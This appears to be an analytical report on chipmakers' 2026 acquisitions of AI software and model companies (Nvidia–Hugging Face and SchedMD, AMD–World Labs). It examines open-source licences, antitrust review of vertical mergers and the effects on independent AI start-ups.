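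Slurm's public record under Nvidia shows no clear sign of favouritism so far. In March, SchedMD's *Slurm Versions 25.11.4 and 25.05.7 are now available* (2026) listed fixes to separate plugins for Nvidia's systems and Amazon's AI chips. Wickberg's *Slurm release candidate version 26.05.0rc1 is available for testing* (2026) announced support for servers connected in a ring or a three-dimensional grid whose edges join up. Google connects many of its TPUs in such a grid, while Nvidia's main AI systems use switches. In November, NVIDIA's *Integrating QPUs into Supercomputing Centers Using Slurm HRES Plugins* (2026) covered using Slurm with quantum processors, which Nvidia does not make.

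This is mildly reassuring, but quantum processors are an easier case than AMD's new accelerators because supercomputing centres usually install them beside GPUs, which Nvidia can sell. An engineer who knows Slurm well suggested to Cherney and Nellis comparing how quickly Nvidia adds support for AMD's 2026 chips with how quickly it supports its own networking hardware. The comparison would need to start from the day each company supplied working hardware or code, since AMD could also cause a delay. Slurm lets administrators list a server's GPUs by hand, so late support would more likely delay AMD's customers than stop them from using Slurm.

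### What an open-source licence protects

Slurm uses version 2 of the GNU General Public License. Anyone may copy and change it, but a company that distributes a changed version must offer its source code on the same terms. Run:ai and Spur use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets a company keep its changes secret. Nvidia could therefore sell a closed, improved version of Run:ai, but it could not easily do that with Slurm, because outside contributors own parts of it. Under either licence, people who already have the code can keep using it whatever Nvidia does.

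Neither licence covers future work. As with Hugging Face's libraries, the owner's staff decide which outside code to accept. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, Nvidia now employs most of the leading Slurm developers, so AMD could write the code for its own chips and still have to wait for Nvidia to include it.

Customers who add the code themselves may lose help when something breaks. Under Nvidia's July 2026 support terms, support may not cover modified versions of Slurm (Nvidia, 2026). Many software companies have a similar rule, which is reasonable because they cannot test every customer's changes. But a national laboratory that depends on paid support would be cautious about installing AMD's version.

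AMD could also fork Slurm. Twenty engineers at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, a trivial sum for AMD. The harder tasks would be finding engineers who know a program of more than 500,000 lines and then persuading cautious supercomputing centres to trust the new version.

Some forks have succeeded. In March 2024 the database company Redis adopted a more restrictive licence. Within days Amazon, Google and Oracle backed a fork called Valkey, and experienced Redis developers worked on it. But that change was abrupt, and users of Slurm or Hugging Face would probably not unite in the same way over slow neglect of AMD's chips.

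AMD has written a new scheduler, Spur, instead of forking Slurm. It created Spur's public code repository on 17 March 2026, three months after Nvidia bought SchedMD, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Spur* (2026). The timing suggests a reaction to the purchase, but AMD may have started work earlier. Spur has about a tenth as much code as Slurm, and Tyagi and colleagues say it does not aim to replace Slurm entirely. Even so, it gives AMD's customers an alternative if Slurm becomes worse for them, and they can keep many of their existing scripts.

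A useful fork of Modular's software would need the compiler as well as the routines written in Mojo. Modular published many of those routines before the sale but kept the compiler closed, planning to open it in 2026. Without an open compiler, competitors could read how Modular handles a matrix multiplication but could not maintain the whole system themselves.

An owner can offer a stronger guarantee by giving a project to an independent foundation and letting people from several companies approve changes. Nvidia has taken a first step with KAI Scheduler, now an early-stage project at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The foundation's involvement makes it easier for outsiders who contribute enough to become maintainers, though it does not give AMD a vote. SchedMD's engineers, who are now part of Nvidia according to NVIDIA's *Slurm* page, still control Slurm's development.

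## How competition authorities judge these purchases

Users of Slurm or Hugging Face can do little to hold Nvidia to its promises, but a competition authority can block a purchase or allow it only on binding conditions. Authorities object most readily when two direct competitors merge, because customers lose a choice. Nvidia and Hugging Face mostly sell different things, as do AMD and World Labs. Lawyers call such deals vertical mergers because the companies work at different layers of the same industry. Customers still have as many chipmakers and model hubs to choose from after these deals. The danger is foreclosure, in which the merged company uses its control of something rivals need to weaken or exclude them.

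### Ability, incentive and harm

The European Commission's 2008 guidelines, as summarised by PYMNTS, set out three steps for judging that danger. Officials first ask whether the merged company could hurt its rivals by cutting them off or serving them badly. They then ask whether doing so would be profitable, and finally whether it would harm customers through higher prices, worse products or less choice. They can object only if the answer to all three questions is yes. American officials reason in much the same way when they enforce the Clayton Act of 1914, which bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

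Nvidia could hurt AMD a little through Hugging Face, whose staff control its search results, its default inference provider and the order in which its libraries support new chips. How much depends on how many developers would notice changes to these and work around them. Jon Peddie Research argues that Nvidia needs only the best path through Hugging Face to lead to its chips, not every model to run on them. Lawyers would call this partial foreclosure, which is much harder to detect than a ban on rival chips.

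### What Nvidia could gain from steering

The incentive step is largely arithmetic. Over one year:

net gain = chip profit margin × (rivals' chip sales won − own chip sales lost) − hub revenue lost

Suppose the companies on the hub spend $20 billion a year on accelerators, $18 billion on Nvidia's chips and $2 billion on rivals'. These amounts are invented, as are the percentages of sales and users that move. Only Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% and Hugging Face's revenue of about $150 million a year are real.

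Nvidia starts to favour its own chips in small ways, and 5% of the rivals' sales, or $100 million, move to Nvidia. It earns $75 million of profit on those sales. A tenth of the hub's users leave in protest, which reduces revenue by $15 million, so Nvidia is $60 million better off.

The result changes if the users who leave also buy fewer Nvidia chips. They would have spent $1.8 billion on those chips, so a cut of only 5% would lose Nvidia $90 million in sales, and steering would cost more than it earns. The last column of the table shows what might happen if Nvidia banned models prepared for rival chips.

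| Invented example, one year | Quiet steering | Quiet steering, and leavers buy less from Nvidia | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' chip sales won | $100 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Share of users who leave | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Nvidia chip sales lost | None | $90 million | $540 million |
| Hub revenue lost | $15 million | $15 million | $90 million |
| Net gain | $60 million | −$7.5 million | −$195 million |

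A ban does badly because it angers Nvidia's own customers. Quiet steering mainly hurts people who use other chips, and they have few Nvidia purchases to cut, so the first column is probably more realistic than the second. Hugging Face's revenue alone is too small to discourage Nvidia. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, so it takes in Hugging Face's annual revenue in under three hours. An independent Hugging Face would lose the same $15 million by favouring Nvidia, with no chip profits to make up for it.

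A case could still fail at the third step. AMD's data centre revenue is about $6.7 billion a quarter, so even the whole $100 million loss would be less than 0.4% of its annual data centre sales, and customers would hardly notice. To show harm, an authority would need evidence that small losses build up over time, for example because developers who never try AMD's chips don't write software for them. A start-up with one chip and few customers would be more vulnerable than AMD.

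### The US Justice Department's questions

Reuters reported on 28 October 2026 that Justice Department officials had been asking about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), they asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that officials asked about the effect on Hugging Face's own competitors. CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, which Reuters attributed to two unnamed people.

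The questions run alongside a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. It covers Nvidia's investments, sales practices and purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD. Wallstreetcn's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report, says officials were also looking into whether Nvidia had offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Customers would find it hard to turn down such an offer while chips are scarce.

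If Nvidia did this, it might have broken the law on monopolies whether or not it buys Hugging Face. It would also be evidence in the merger review that Nvidia uses a strong position in one product to sell another. The allegation is unproven, and Wallstreetcn points out that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing.

Nvidia declined to comment on the inquiry. It has responded publicly to the underlying concern by promising to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' chips and clouds, and by arguing that the site will gain resources. The Justice Department also declined to discuss the case, but told Reuters that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", which Stan explains is the White House's term for AI. The statement suggests that the department does not want to seem hostile to the AI industry, but gives little indication of how officials will treat this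 deal.

Officials have also asked whether Nvidia arranged its deal with Groq to avoid a merger review. Companies generally have to report buying a large business, but not taking a non-exclusive licence from it or hiring its staff. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two US senators, wrote to Huang in March that the deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". In The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, an Nvidia spokesperson called the deal an example of "the American system working as designed". The article says that officials could seek fines but are unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. Nvidia is buying all of Hugging Face, so it cannot avoid a review in the same way.

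### How a US review proceeds

Companies planning a merger of this size must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and one of them reviews the deal. The companies then usually have to wait 30 days before closing. During that time, officials read the documents filed with the notification and often call customers and competitors. If they have no serious concerns, they can let the 30 days run out. The buyer can also withdraw and refile its notification, which gives officials another 30 days.

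If officials want to investigate further, they issue a "second request", a demand for internal documents and data that usually takes the companies months to answer. The companies cannot complete the merger until both have substantially complied and a further waiting period, normally 30 days, has passed. If officials still object, they have to ask a court to stop it.

According to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, no second request about Hugging Face had become public by 29 October. None appears to have become public since. This is only weak evidence that officials have not issued one, because merger notifications are confidential and the Justice Department does not normally announce second requests. Nvidia might disclose one in its quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but that report was late. On 4 December Nvidia blamed weaknesses in its financial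 controls for the delay and said it planned to file within the five-day extension, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*.

Nvidia's timetable suggests that it expected a long review. Nvidia and Hugging Face signed their agreement on 2 September and could have closed in the autumn if an American review had ended after 30 days. Nvidia instead forecast a close in the first half of 2027, though it may have been allowing for reviews in other countries. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the target had not changed and that the deal still needed regulatory clearance.

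### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission probably has no automatic right to review the purchase. Even the more lenient of its two sales tests requires at least two of the companies to each have EU sales above €100 million. Hugging Face would have to earn roughly three quarters of its worldwide revenue in the EU to meet that threshold. But a national authority can refer a smaller deal to the Commission. Germany, for example, can review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations there, and could then ask the Commission to take over. The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case by early December.

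France is separately investigating Nvidia over competition concerns, according to Stan. The French economy minister, Roland Lescure, called the Hugging Face sale a "wake-up call", but he was referring to Europe's shortage of capital for start-ups, according to Jon Peddie Research.

Britain changed its rules in January 2025 to make deals like this easier to review. The Competition and Markets Authority can now examine a merger if one company supplies at least a third of some product in the UK, that company has UK sales above £350 million, and the other company has a link to the country. Nvidia very likely meets the first two conditions. Companies do not have to notify the authority, but it can start a review itself.

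Chinese regulators can also review deals that fall below their usual sales thresholds. Hugging Face probably earns little in mainland China, where the authorities have blocked the site since 2023. But Chinese laboratories publish many of their models on it to reach users abroad, so China has an interest in who owns it.

### The Arm and Run:ai precedents

Nvidia's largest attempted purchase failed over the same kind of concern. In September 2020 it agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, which designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, many of which competed with Nvidia. The British authority planned to examine whether Arm would have a reason to withdraw its designs from Nvidia's rivals, raise their prices or give them worse service, according to ITPro's *EU to investigate Nvidia's ARM takeover*. The European Commission also worried that licensees might stop sharing confidential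 information with Arm if a competitor owned it, vpnMentor reported. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later.

Supporters of the Arm deal argued, as people now do about Hugging Face, that a buyer would not drive away the customers of a company it had paid so much for. One asked in Fortune (2021) whether anyone would "spend $40 billion to pour down the drain" in that way. The argument was weak for Arm because its customers could not leave quickly. A phone chipmaker would have had to replace its processor designs and adapt a great deal of software. The argument is stronger for Hugging Face because a developer who dislikes it can often download the same model elsewhere in an afternoon.

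Run:ai, which made software for sharing accelerators, had an easier review. The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions in December 2024. It thought Nvidia was probably dominant in data centre GPUs, but found that Run:ai was a small supplier and that customers had credible alternatives. Hugging Face falls somewhere between the two precedents because it is far more important in its field than Run:ai was, but easier to do without than Arm.

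The Commission could review the Run:ai deal only because Italy asked it to. The deal was below the normal thresholds in both Italy and the EU, but Italian law lets the national authority "call in" some smaller deals, a power Wolters Kluwer describes as quite broad. The EU's highest court had ruled in September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission may accept referrals only from countries that can review the deal themselves. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, notes that Italy's power arguably meets that requirement but leaves companies unable to tell quickly whether a small deal will face a review.

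The law firm Weil points out that Nvidia challenged the referral in court even though the Commission had cleared its purchase of Run:ai. According to the notice in EUR-Lex, Nvidia objected to "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". A win would not affect the Run:ai purchase, but it could make it harder for national authorities to refer Nvidia's later purchases to the Commission. Germany's rule has a fixed price threshold, so a ruling against Italy's approach might not prevent a German referral of Hugging Face.

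### Why AMD's purchase closed in seven weeks

AMD and World Labs closed their deal 48 days after signing it. That is long enough to prepare a US notification and wait 30 days, but far too short for a second request. US authorities therefore seem to have had no serious objection.

Rivals do not need World Labs the way many of them need Hugging Face. If AMD made Atlas work only on its own chips, Nvidia's customers could use Cosmos, and Google's customers could use Google's models. AMD also earns less than a tenth of the accelerator revenue that it and Nvidia earn together. The Commission's guidelines treat a share below 30% in each market as one sign that a vertical merger is unlikely to cause harm.

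A chipmaker with a small market share can still have an incentive to steer customers. In the invented example, hub users spend $18 billion on Nvidia's chips and only $2 billion on those of its rivals. If AMD had bought Hugging Face, it could have tried to win some of that $18 billion, whereas Nvidia has only the $2 billion to gain. Authorities would probably still have worried less about AMD, because Nvidia could lose several per cent of its sales and remain far ahead, and customers might benefit from a stronger second supplier. If Nvidia had bought World Labs, authorities would also have had to consider the deal as a merger of competitors, because Nvidia already develops Cosmos.

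| Purchase | Buyer's position | How much rivals need the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Arm | Leading GPU maker | Heavily, with no quick replacement | Abandoned after 17 months |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | Probably dominant in data centre GPUs | Little | Closed after eight months |
| AMD and World Labs | Distant second among merchant chipmakers | Hardly at all | Closed after 48 days |
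| Nvidia and Hugging Face | About 90% of merchant accelerator sales | Considerably, though users have workarounds | Pending on 4 December 2026 |

### The argument that these mergers lower costs

Vertical mergers can make products cheaper. When two companies each add a profit margin to products that customers use together, a single owner may earn more by cutting one margin and selling more of the other product. Authorities have to weigh this benefit against the risk of foreclosure.

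There is little room to cut Hugging Face's prices, because most of the site is free and it adds no markup to inference providers' prices. A better argument for the purchase is that Nvidia can afford to improve the site and has a reason to keep it free, since free models help sell chips. Jon Peddie Research expects Nvidia's free cash flow to be near $200 billion in its 2027 financial year. An opinion article in Brussels Report applies this argument to European hospitals and research institutions, but accepts that Europe will gain digital sovereignty only if Hugging Face stays neutral.

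An authority would ask whether Hugging Face could have got the money without selling itself to Nvidia. It probably could have, since other companies wanted to buy it. AMD could make a stronger case that the benefits of its purchase depended on ownership, but an authority would expect a specific example, and AMD has not given one yet.

### Whether an authority could enforce Nvidia's promises

Authorities can turn a company's promises into legal conditions, and American officials have become more willing to do so. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) gives the example of Boeing's purchase of Spirit AeroSystems, an aircraft parts maker. The settlement required Boeing to sell part of the business and continue supplying its rivals. Conditions of this kind had been out of favour for most of the previous decade.

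A supply condition is fairly easy to check, because a rival knows whether its parts have arrived. An order to keep Hugging Face "neutral" would be much harder to enforce, so a useful condition would have to be more specific. It could require Hugging Face to review AMD's code as quickly as Nvidia's, publish the rule that chooses the default inference provider, and keep usage records away from Nvidia's sales staff. An outside monitor with access to the site's code and logs could check all of this. Search rankings would still be difficult to check, because staff have good reasons to change them often.

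Past cases give some reason to doubt that such commitments work. In 2010 the Justice Department let the concert promoter Live Nation merge with Ticketmaster on condition that it did not punish venues for using other ticket sellers. In 2019 the department accused the company of repeatedly breaking the terms and had them tightened and extended. In 2021 the British authority decided that Nvidia's proposed commitments in the Arm case would not solve the problem. ITPro quotes a source who told the Financial Times that there was "no real way to preserve neutrality".

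Conditions on a purchase can also conflict with another country's laws. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, subject to conditions. Chinese regulators have since made a preliminary finding that Nvidia broke those conditions by selling weaker products in China to comply with American export controls, according to a summary of Nvidia's annual report by Game Industry Library (2026). Nvidia could face fines and restrictions on its business in China.

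Nvidia's recent management troubles give authorities another reason to want more than Huang's personal assurance. Huang, who made the promises about Hugging Face, left the chief executive's job on 12 November and returned on 1 December. Delangue said the changes had not derailed the deal. In its notice about the late quarterly report, which Dina quotes, Nvidia said that senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". The notice concerned financial reporting, but an authority might also hesitate to rely on Nvidia to report whether it was keeping its promises.

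Contracts with rivals could reduce this problem. When Microsoft bought the games company Activision Blizzard, it signed ten-year agreements to keep supplying Call of Duty to competitors. An American judge gave weight to those agreements in 2023 when she refused to block the deal. Nvidia could offer AMD and Google similar contracts, with deadlines for reviewing their code and penalties for missing them. AMD's engineers would notice a delay long before an official did, and AMD could sue without waiting for the Justice Department to act.

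## Effects on independent AI companies

AMD has the resources to sue Nvidia over a broken contract, but a start-up that depends on one chipmaker for its hardware, part of its funding and some of its customers can hardly risk complaining. World Labs had this kind of relationship with AMD well before the sale, although Nvidia, AMD's main competitor, also owned shares in World Labs.

### One chipmaker in several roles

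A start-up that trains its own models spends much of its money on computing, so it cares a great deal how its chip supplier treats it. A chipmaker can deliver chips early or lend engineers who make the start-up's programs run faster. It can also help with sales, as AMD promised to do for World Labs "alongside our cloud partners". But the more the start-up tunes its code for one maker's chips, the more expensive it becomes to switch to another's.

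When the chipmaker also invests, it gets a share of any profit and usually sees the start-up's accounts. The investment may cost it less than it would cost a venture fund, because some of the money comes back as chip sales:

net cost of the stake = investment − gross margin × extra chips bought

If a start-up raises $100 million from Nvidia and spends $60 million of it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia earns $45 million on those chips at a gross margin of 75%, so the stake's net cost is $55 million. AMD's margin is 56%, so the same arrangement would cost it about $66 million. An investment fund would pay the full $100 million, so a chipmaker can accept a higher valuation. The saving disappears if the start-up would have bought the chips anyway, or if chips are so scarce that another customer would have taken them. It shrinks if the start-up rents its chips from a cloud company, which keeps part of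 the money.

Under its warrant for OpenAI, by contrast, AMD gives shares to its customer. Few customers place orders large enough to get such terms, so a laboratory of 70 people has to sell its own shares instead.

Chipmakers increasingly compete with the start-ups they fund. Lisa Su says in The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026) that AMD will expand its contribution to "both open as well as proprietary models". Hinchliffe describes Fei-Fei Li's new job as part of turning AMD into "an AI platform company". Another world-model start-up that uses AMD's chips must now consider how much of its unreleased work to show AMD's engineers.

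A chipmaker that already owns shares is also well placed to buy the whole company. Other bidders know it has seen the accounts and may worry that outbidding it would mean paying too much. This can discourage competing offers even if the shareholder has no contractual right to buy first. Founders can reduce the problem by having two chipmakers as shareholders, since both then know enough to bid. World Labs had at least three chipmaker shareholders, but Nvidia and Intel are not known to have made an offer.

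### Nvidia's shares in World Labs

Nvidia, AMD and Intel all invested through their venture arms in the first $230 million World Labs raised, according to The Decoder's *Startup founded by 'godmother of AI'*. AMD says it first invested in the Series B, so the $230 million probably covered more than one round. Nvidia and AMD invested again in February 2026. World Labs' *About Us* page lists 20 investors, including Samsung, which also makes chips.

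The size of Nvidia's stake in World Labs is not public, and there is no sign that Nvidia sold it before AMD's purchase. AMD paid in new shares, so if Nvidia still held its stake on 13 November, it became a shareholder in its main competitor. If the stake was 1%, it would have become roughly 150,000 AMD shares, worth $82 million at the average price used in the deal. That is less than 0.01% of AMD, far too little to influence the company.

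Amazon similarly received 822,234 AMD shares in 2025, then worth $84.4 million, because it had owned part of ZT Group, a server maker that AMD bought. Peddie, in *Does Amazon’s AMD shares mean overnight delivery of Ryzens?*, took the figures from a quarterly report that large investors must file on their US-listed shares. Nvidia's report of this kind for 31 December 2026 is due by mid-February 2027. Any AMD shares it lists most likely came from World Labs. If it lists none, Nvidia may still have received some and sold them before 31 December.

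Nvidia probably profited from the sale, but its money had helped build a laboratory that now advises AMD on chip design. A minority shareholder usually cannot stop a sale that the majority approves. A start-up that accepts money from a chipmaker may therefore keep more freedom than its list of investors suggests, at least while no single chipmaker has a large stake or a veto.

### World Labs' customers and products

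World Labs did not mention its customers when it announced the sale, but its products have remained available so far. In mid-November its home page still offered tools for rebuilding a scene from photographs, changing its lighting and converting it into a form that game developers can use. Customers could also use Atlas from their own applications or from Blender, a 3D design program. The jobs link led to AMD's recruitment site, which was the clearest sign of the new owner.

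In January, World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) invited developers to build Marble's scene generation into their products, but by mid-November the developer link on the company's site led to Atlas. The sale probably did not cause this change of model, because World Labs had said on 1 September that Atlas would power future versions of Marble. Customers who use either model over the internet do not choose the chip it runs on, so AMD could move the service to its own GPUs and they would notice only a change in speed, price or reliability.

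Autodesk, which makes design software, has more at stake. It invested $200 million in the February round, according to The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars*. It also became an adviser to World Labs and was to be closely involved in research, according to Frontier Enterprise's *World Labs musters $1 billion in fresh funds*. If the round valued World Labs at $5 billion including the new money, Autodesk's share of the sale was worth about $328 million. That is a good return for seven months, but Autodesk had also wanted influence over the research. It now has shares in a very large chipmaker, and neither company has said whether the advisory role will continue.

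Many of Autodesk's customers use Nvidia's graphics cards, so Autodesk would be at a disadvantage if future versions of Atlas ran well only on AMD's chips. World Labs plans to release Atlas's code and parameters. Anyone could then test the model on both makers' chips and, if the licence allows, make it faster on the chips that run it more slowly. That would protect customers for one generation of the model, but AMD has not promised to release every later version this way.

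### What other world-model companies did

Huxiu argues that nearly every important world-model company now has ties to a large owner of computing power, and that neutral ones are becoming rare. It cites four companies, but the evidence for its account of each varies a good deal. Of the four, only Runway and Odyssey dealt with a merchant chipmaker.

| Company | Reported event | Date | Sum | Evidence |
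|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decart | Anthropic ended talks to buy it | 8 September 2026 | About $6 billion | Huxiu, citing Bloomberg |
| General Intuition | Refused an offer from OpenAI | Undated in Huxiu | Up to $500 million | Huxiu, citing the chief executive |
| Runway | Raised money from Nvidia and AMD | February 2026 | $315 million | SiliconANGLE and Huxiu |
| Odyssey | Raised money from Amazon and AMD | By October 2026 | $310 million | Huxiu and gentic.news, which disagree about Nvidia |

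Decart is an Israeli company whose Oasis model generates a playable game world at 20 frames a second. Huxiu says it wanted to sell itself but could not. The reported price in its failed talks with Anthropic was not far below what AMD agreed to pay for World Labs three weeks later, so the failure does not show that buyers had lost interest in world models. Anthropic develops models and mostly buys or rents its chips, so its reasons for wanting Decart, or for dropping the deal, may have had little to do with hardware.

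General Intuition grew out of Medal, a site where people share video game clips, and trains its models on more than two billion of them. According to Huxiu, its chief executive confirmed turning down OpenAI, and the company later raised money at a valuation above $2 billion from backers including Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt. Earlier American reports described OpenAI's $500 million offer as a bid for Medal in late 2024, before General Intuition was a separate company. If they are right, the refusal came almost two years before the September purchases and is weak evidence of how start-ups have responded to them, though it does show that a company with rare data and rich backers can refuse a large buyer.

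Runway is the best-documented case. SiliconANGLE (2026) confirms that both Nvidia and AMD took part in its $315 million funding round. Runway's GWM-1 model lets robotics companies test their software in simulations. Huxiu expects Runway to face growing pressure to choose between the two investors, but gives no example of either one asking it to. Runway already had closer ties to Nvidia. When it introduced its Gen-4.5 video model in December 2025, it said it had developed the model entirely on Nvidia's GPUs.

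Since AMD bought World Labs in November, both of Runway's chipmaker investors, Nvidia and AMD, have owned products that compete with its world model, GWM-1. In February, only Nvidia had one. Runway might reasonably become more careful about what it tells the two companies, though neither has an obvious reason to stop selling it chips.

Accounts of Odyssey's funding conflict. Huxiu reports that Nvidia's venture arm invested in February 2026 and that a later $310 million round included Amazon and AMD's venture arm, which it treats as Odyssey moving between chipmakers. gentic.news' *Amazon, Nvidia, AMD Lead $310M Odyssey ML Round at $1.45B Valuation*, a machine-written summary, says Nvidia also took part in the later round. If so, Odyssey added AMD without leaving Nvidia, much as Runway did.

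Huxiu explains the shortage of neutral companies as a loop. Companies need computing power to collect and process data, data to train models, and models to influence what future chips can do. Huxiu argues that start-ups lack all of these, so they are bought or pushed aside. This argument is too simple, since General Intuition started with its own data and raised the money for computing afterwards. Also, none of the four companies belonged to a chipmaker when Huxiu published its article. Among these companies, accepting a chipmaker as a minority investor is much more common than selling to one.

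### Companies that train models

Computing power is the clearest gain for a laboratory that sells itself to a chipmaker. Li said in the interview reported by The Straits Times that World Labs' ambitions had increased its need for computing power. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, 10,000 accelerators cost $263 million a year, more than a quarter of what World Labs raised in February. AMD can supply its own chips at cost, although during a shortage this leaves it with fewer to sell. AMD can also wait longer for results than most venture funds, which must return money to their investors within about ten years.

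Founders and early investors have also received high prices, as the three largest purchases of software and model companies show.

| Company | Last known valuation | Sale price | Increase | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | $4.5 billion | $12.93 billion | 2.9 times | 3 years |
| Modular | $1.6 billion | $3.9 billion | 2.4 times | 9 months |
| World Labs | $5 billion | $8.2 billion | 1.6 times | 7 months |

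These increases look less remarkable beside the rise in chip shares. AMD's share price had nearly tripled in 2026 by late September, according to The Straits Times, so someone who bought AMD shares in January did better than World Labs' February investors. The higher share price also helped AMD pay for World Labs. According to Huxiu, AMD had only $5.1 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June, too little for the purchase, but it could issue fewer than 15 million shares instead. Qualcomm also paid for Modular in shares. If chip shares fell sharply, start-ups would probably receive lower offers. The table leaves out companies that looked for a buyer and didn't find one.

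Companies that stay independent may suffer most from free models. Suppose a company charges $1 to generate a scene that costs it 20 cents to compute, and spends the other 80 cents on research and training. If a chipmaker releases a similar model free, anyone can host it and charge 25 cents. The independent company can match that price, but then has only 5 cents per scene to put towards its next model. The chipmaker can recover its training costs by selling accelerators.

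Nvidia was already releasing free models with Cosmos, and AMD will do the same if World Labs releases Atlas as planned. The sale would then have made World Labs, a company hurt by free models, a supplier of them. Runway and Odyssey can still compete on quality or build products that customers cannot easily assemble from a free model. They can also study Atlas and reuse parts of it, if its licence allows.

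It is too early to measure how the purchases have affected independent companies' funding or market share. Nvidia and AMD announced their deals in September, and a large funding round can take months to arrange. World Labs and Runway raised their money in February. Huxiu described Odyssey's round only a week after AMD's announcement, so Odyssey's investors had probably committed before then. There also appear to be no comparable figures for independent companies' market share before and after September. Useful evidence would include the number of new rounds without a chipmaker investor, and whether the companies raising them wait longer for chips.

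### Companies that sell inference

Many of the models an inference company runs are free and were trained by other companies, so Cosmos, or Atlas if it were free, would give it another service to sell. It would also benefit if Modular or AMD's engineers made AMD's chips easier to use, because it could then buy whichever accelerators gave the most output per dollar and keep some of the savings.

An independent provider is vulnerable because it depends on chipmakers for hardware and sometimes on Hugging Face for customers. Consider a hypothetical provider with $100 million in revenue, $30 million of it through Hugging Face, and $90 million in costs, mostly long-term rent for chips. If a new default rule sends half of its Hugging Face business elsewhere, the provider loses $15 million in revenue, and its $10 million profit becomes a $5 million loss unless it can cut its costs. A provider that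 sells mostly to customers directly would be barely affected. Providers do not publish how much of their business comes through Hugging Face.

Some inference companies have tried to keep good relations with both large GPU makers. Fireworks, for example, had taken investment from both Nvidia and AMD by 2024. Those investments give both chipmakers a reason to help Fireworks, but do not stop either from buying a competitor or starting a similar service.

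Customers also risk losing the service altogether after a sale. Nvidia bought OctoAI, an inference company, in September 2024, and OctoAI closed its public service at the end of October, leaving customers only weeks to move their work elsewhere. World Labs' customers have fared better, but OctoAI is the more worrying example for small inference companies, because a chipmaker may want such a company for its engineers and have little use for a service that competes with the chipmaker's customers.

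### Companies that only publish on a hub

A company that publishes a model on Hugging Face but trains and hosts it elsewhere depends much less on Nvidia. It can upload the same files to another hub in an afternoon and link to both from its website. Well-known laboratories would lose little if Hugging Face ranked their models lower in its search results, because developers look for those models by name.

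Small publishers rely more than large ones on people finding them by chance. For example, a start-up that has adapted an open model to read medical forms may get most of its users from searches and recommendations. If Nvidia's models ranked highest in these, the start-up might get fewer downloads without learning why. It could ask users to register directly, which would also give it its own record of who uses the model, but some would leave rather than fill in a form.

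Nvidia's ownership could not have caused any of this by early December, because the purchase had not closed. Publishers still have time to record their search positions and download numbers for comparison. Some changes are likely even without favouritism, since thousands of new models appear on the site every week.

### Buyers that do not sell chips

A start-up can lose its neutrality by selling to a company that owns an AI model developer, as well as by selling to a chipmaker. SpaceX, which has owned Grok developer xAI since February 2026, bought Anysphere, the maker of the coding assistant Cursor.

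Cursor had let programmers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, so its users had more reason to worry about their choice of models than about chips. SpaceX could make Grok the default or give it features that the other models lacked. DevOps.com reported in December that SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. The new name publicly ties the product to one family of models, which goes further than anything AMD had visibly done to World Labs by then. The name change does not prove that SpaceX has made other companies' models work worse.

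Nvidia also invested in Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, joining Google in a November 2025 funding round that valued the company at $29.3 billion. Google thus helped finance a company that ended up with the owner of a competing model, much as Nvidia did with World Labs.

The least harmful buyer depends on what the start-up needs to stay neutral about. A chipmaker may be a reasonable owner for a coding assistant, which needs to stay neutral between models, because customers can switch models without hurting the chipmaker as long as they all run on its hardware. A model company that uses several kinds of chip may be a better owner for a compiler, which needs to stay neutral between chips. Neither arrangement is perfectly safe, because Nvidia develops its own models and many model companies now favour one chip.

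### Partnerships in China

Chinese chipmakers have mostly worked with model teams without buying them. Huxiu says the chipmakers lack AMD's ability to make large acquisitions. They may lack the cash, but Moore Threads, a GPU designer in Beijing, has been listed in Shanghai since December 2025 and could offer its own shares, as AMD did. It may instead have less need than AMD to buy a lab.

Pony.ai, a self-driving car company, agreed in February 2026 to train and test its world model on Moore Threads' S5000 accelerators. Huxiu says it was the first time Pony.ai had used Chinese chips on a large scale for this work. Pony.ai did not have to drop Nvidia, whose chips its robotaxis use. Moore Threads also does joint research with the start-up GigaAI, and a team at Peking University trained its EvoPhys-World model entirely on the S5000.

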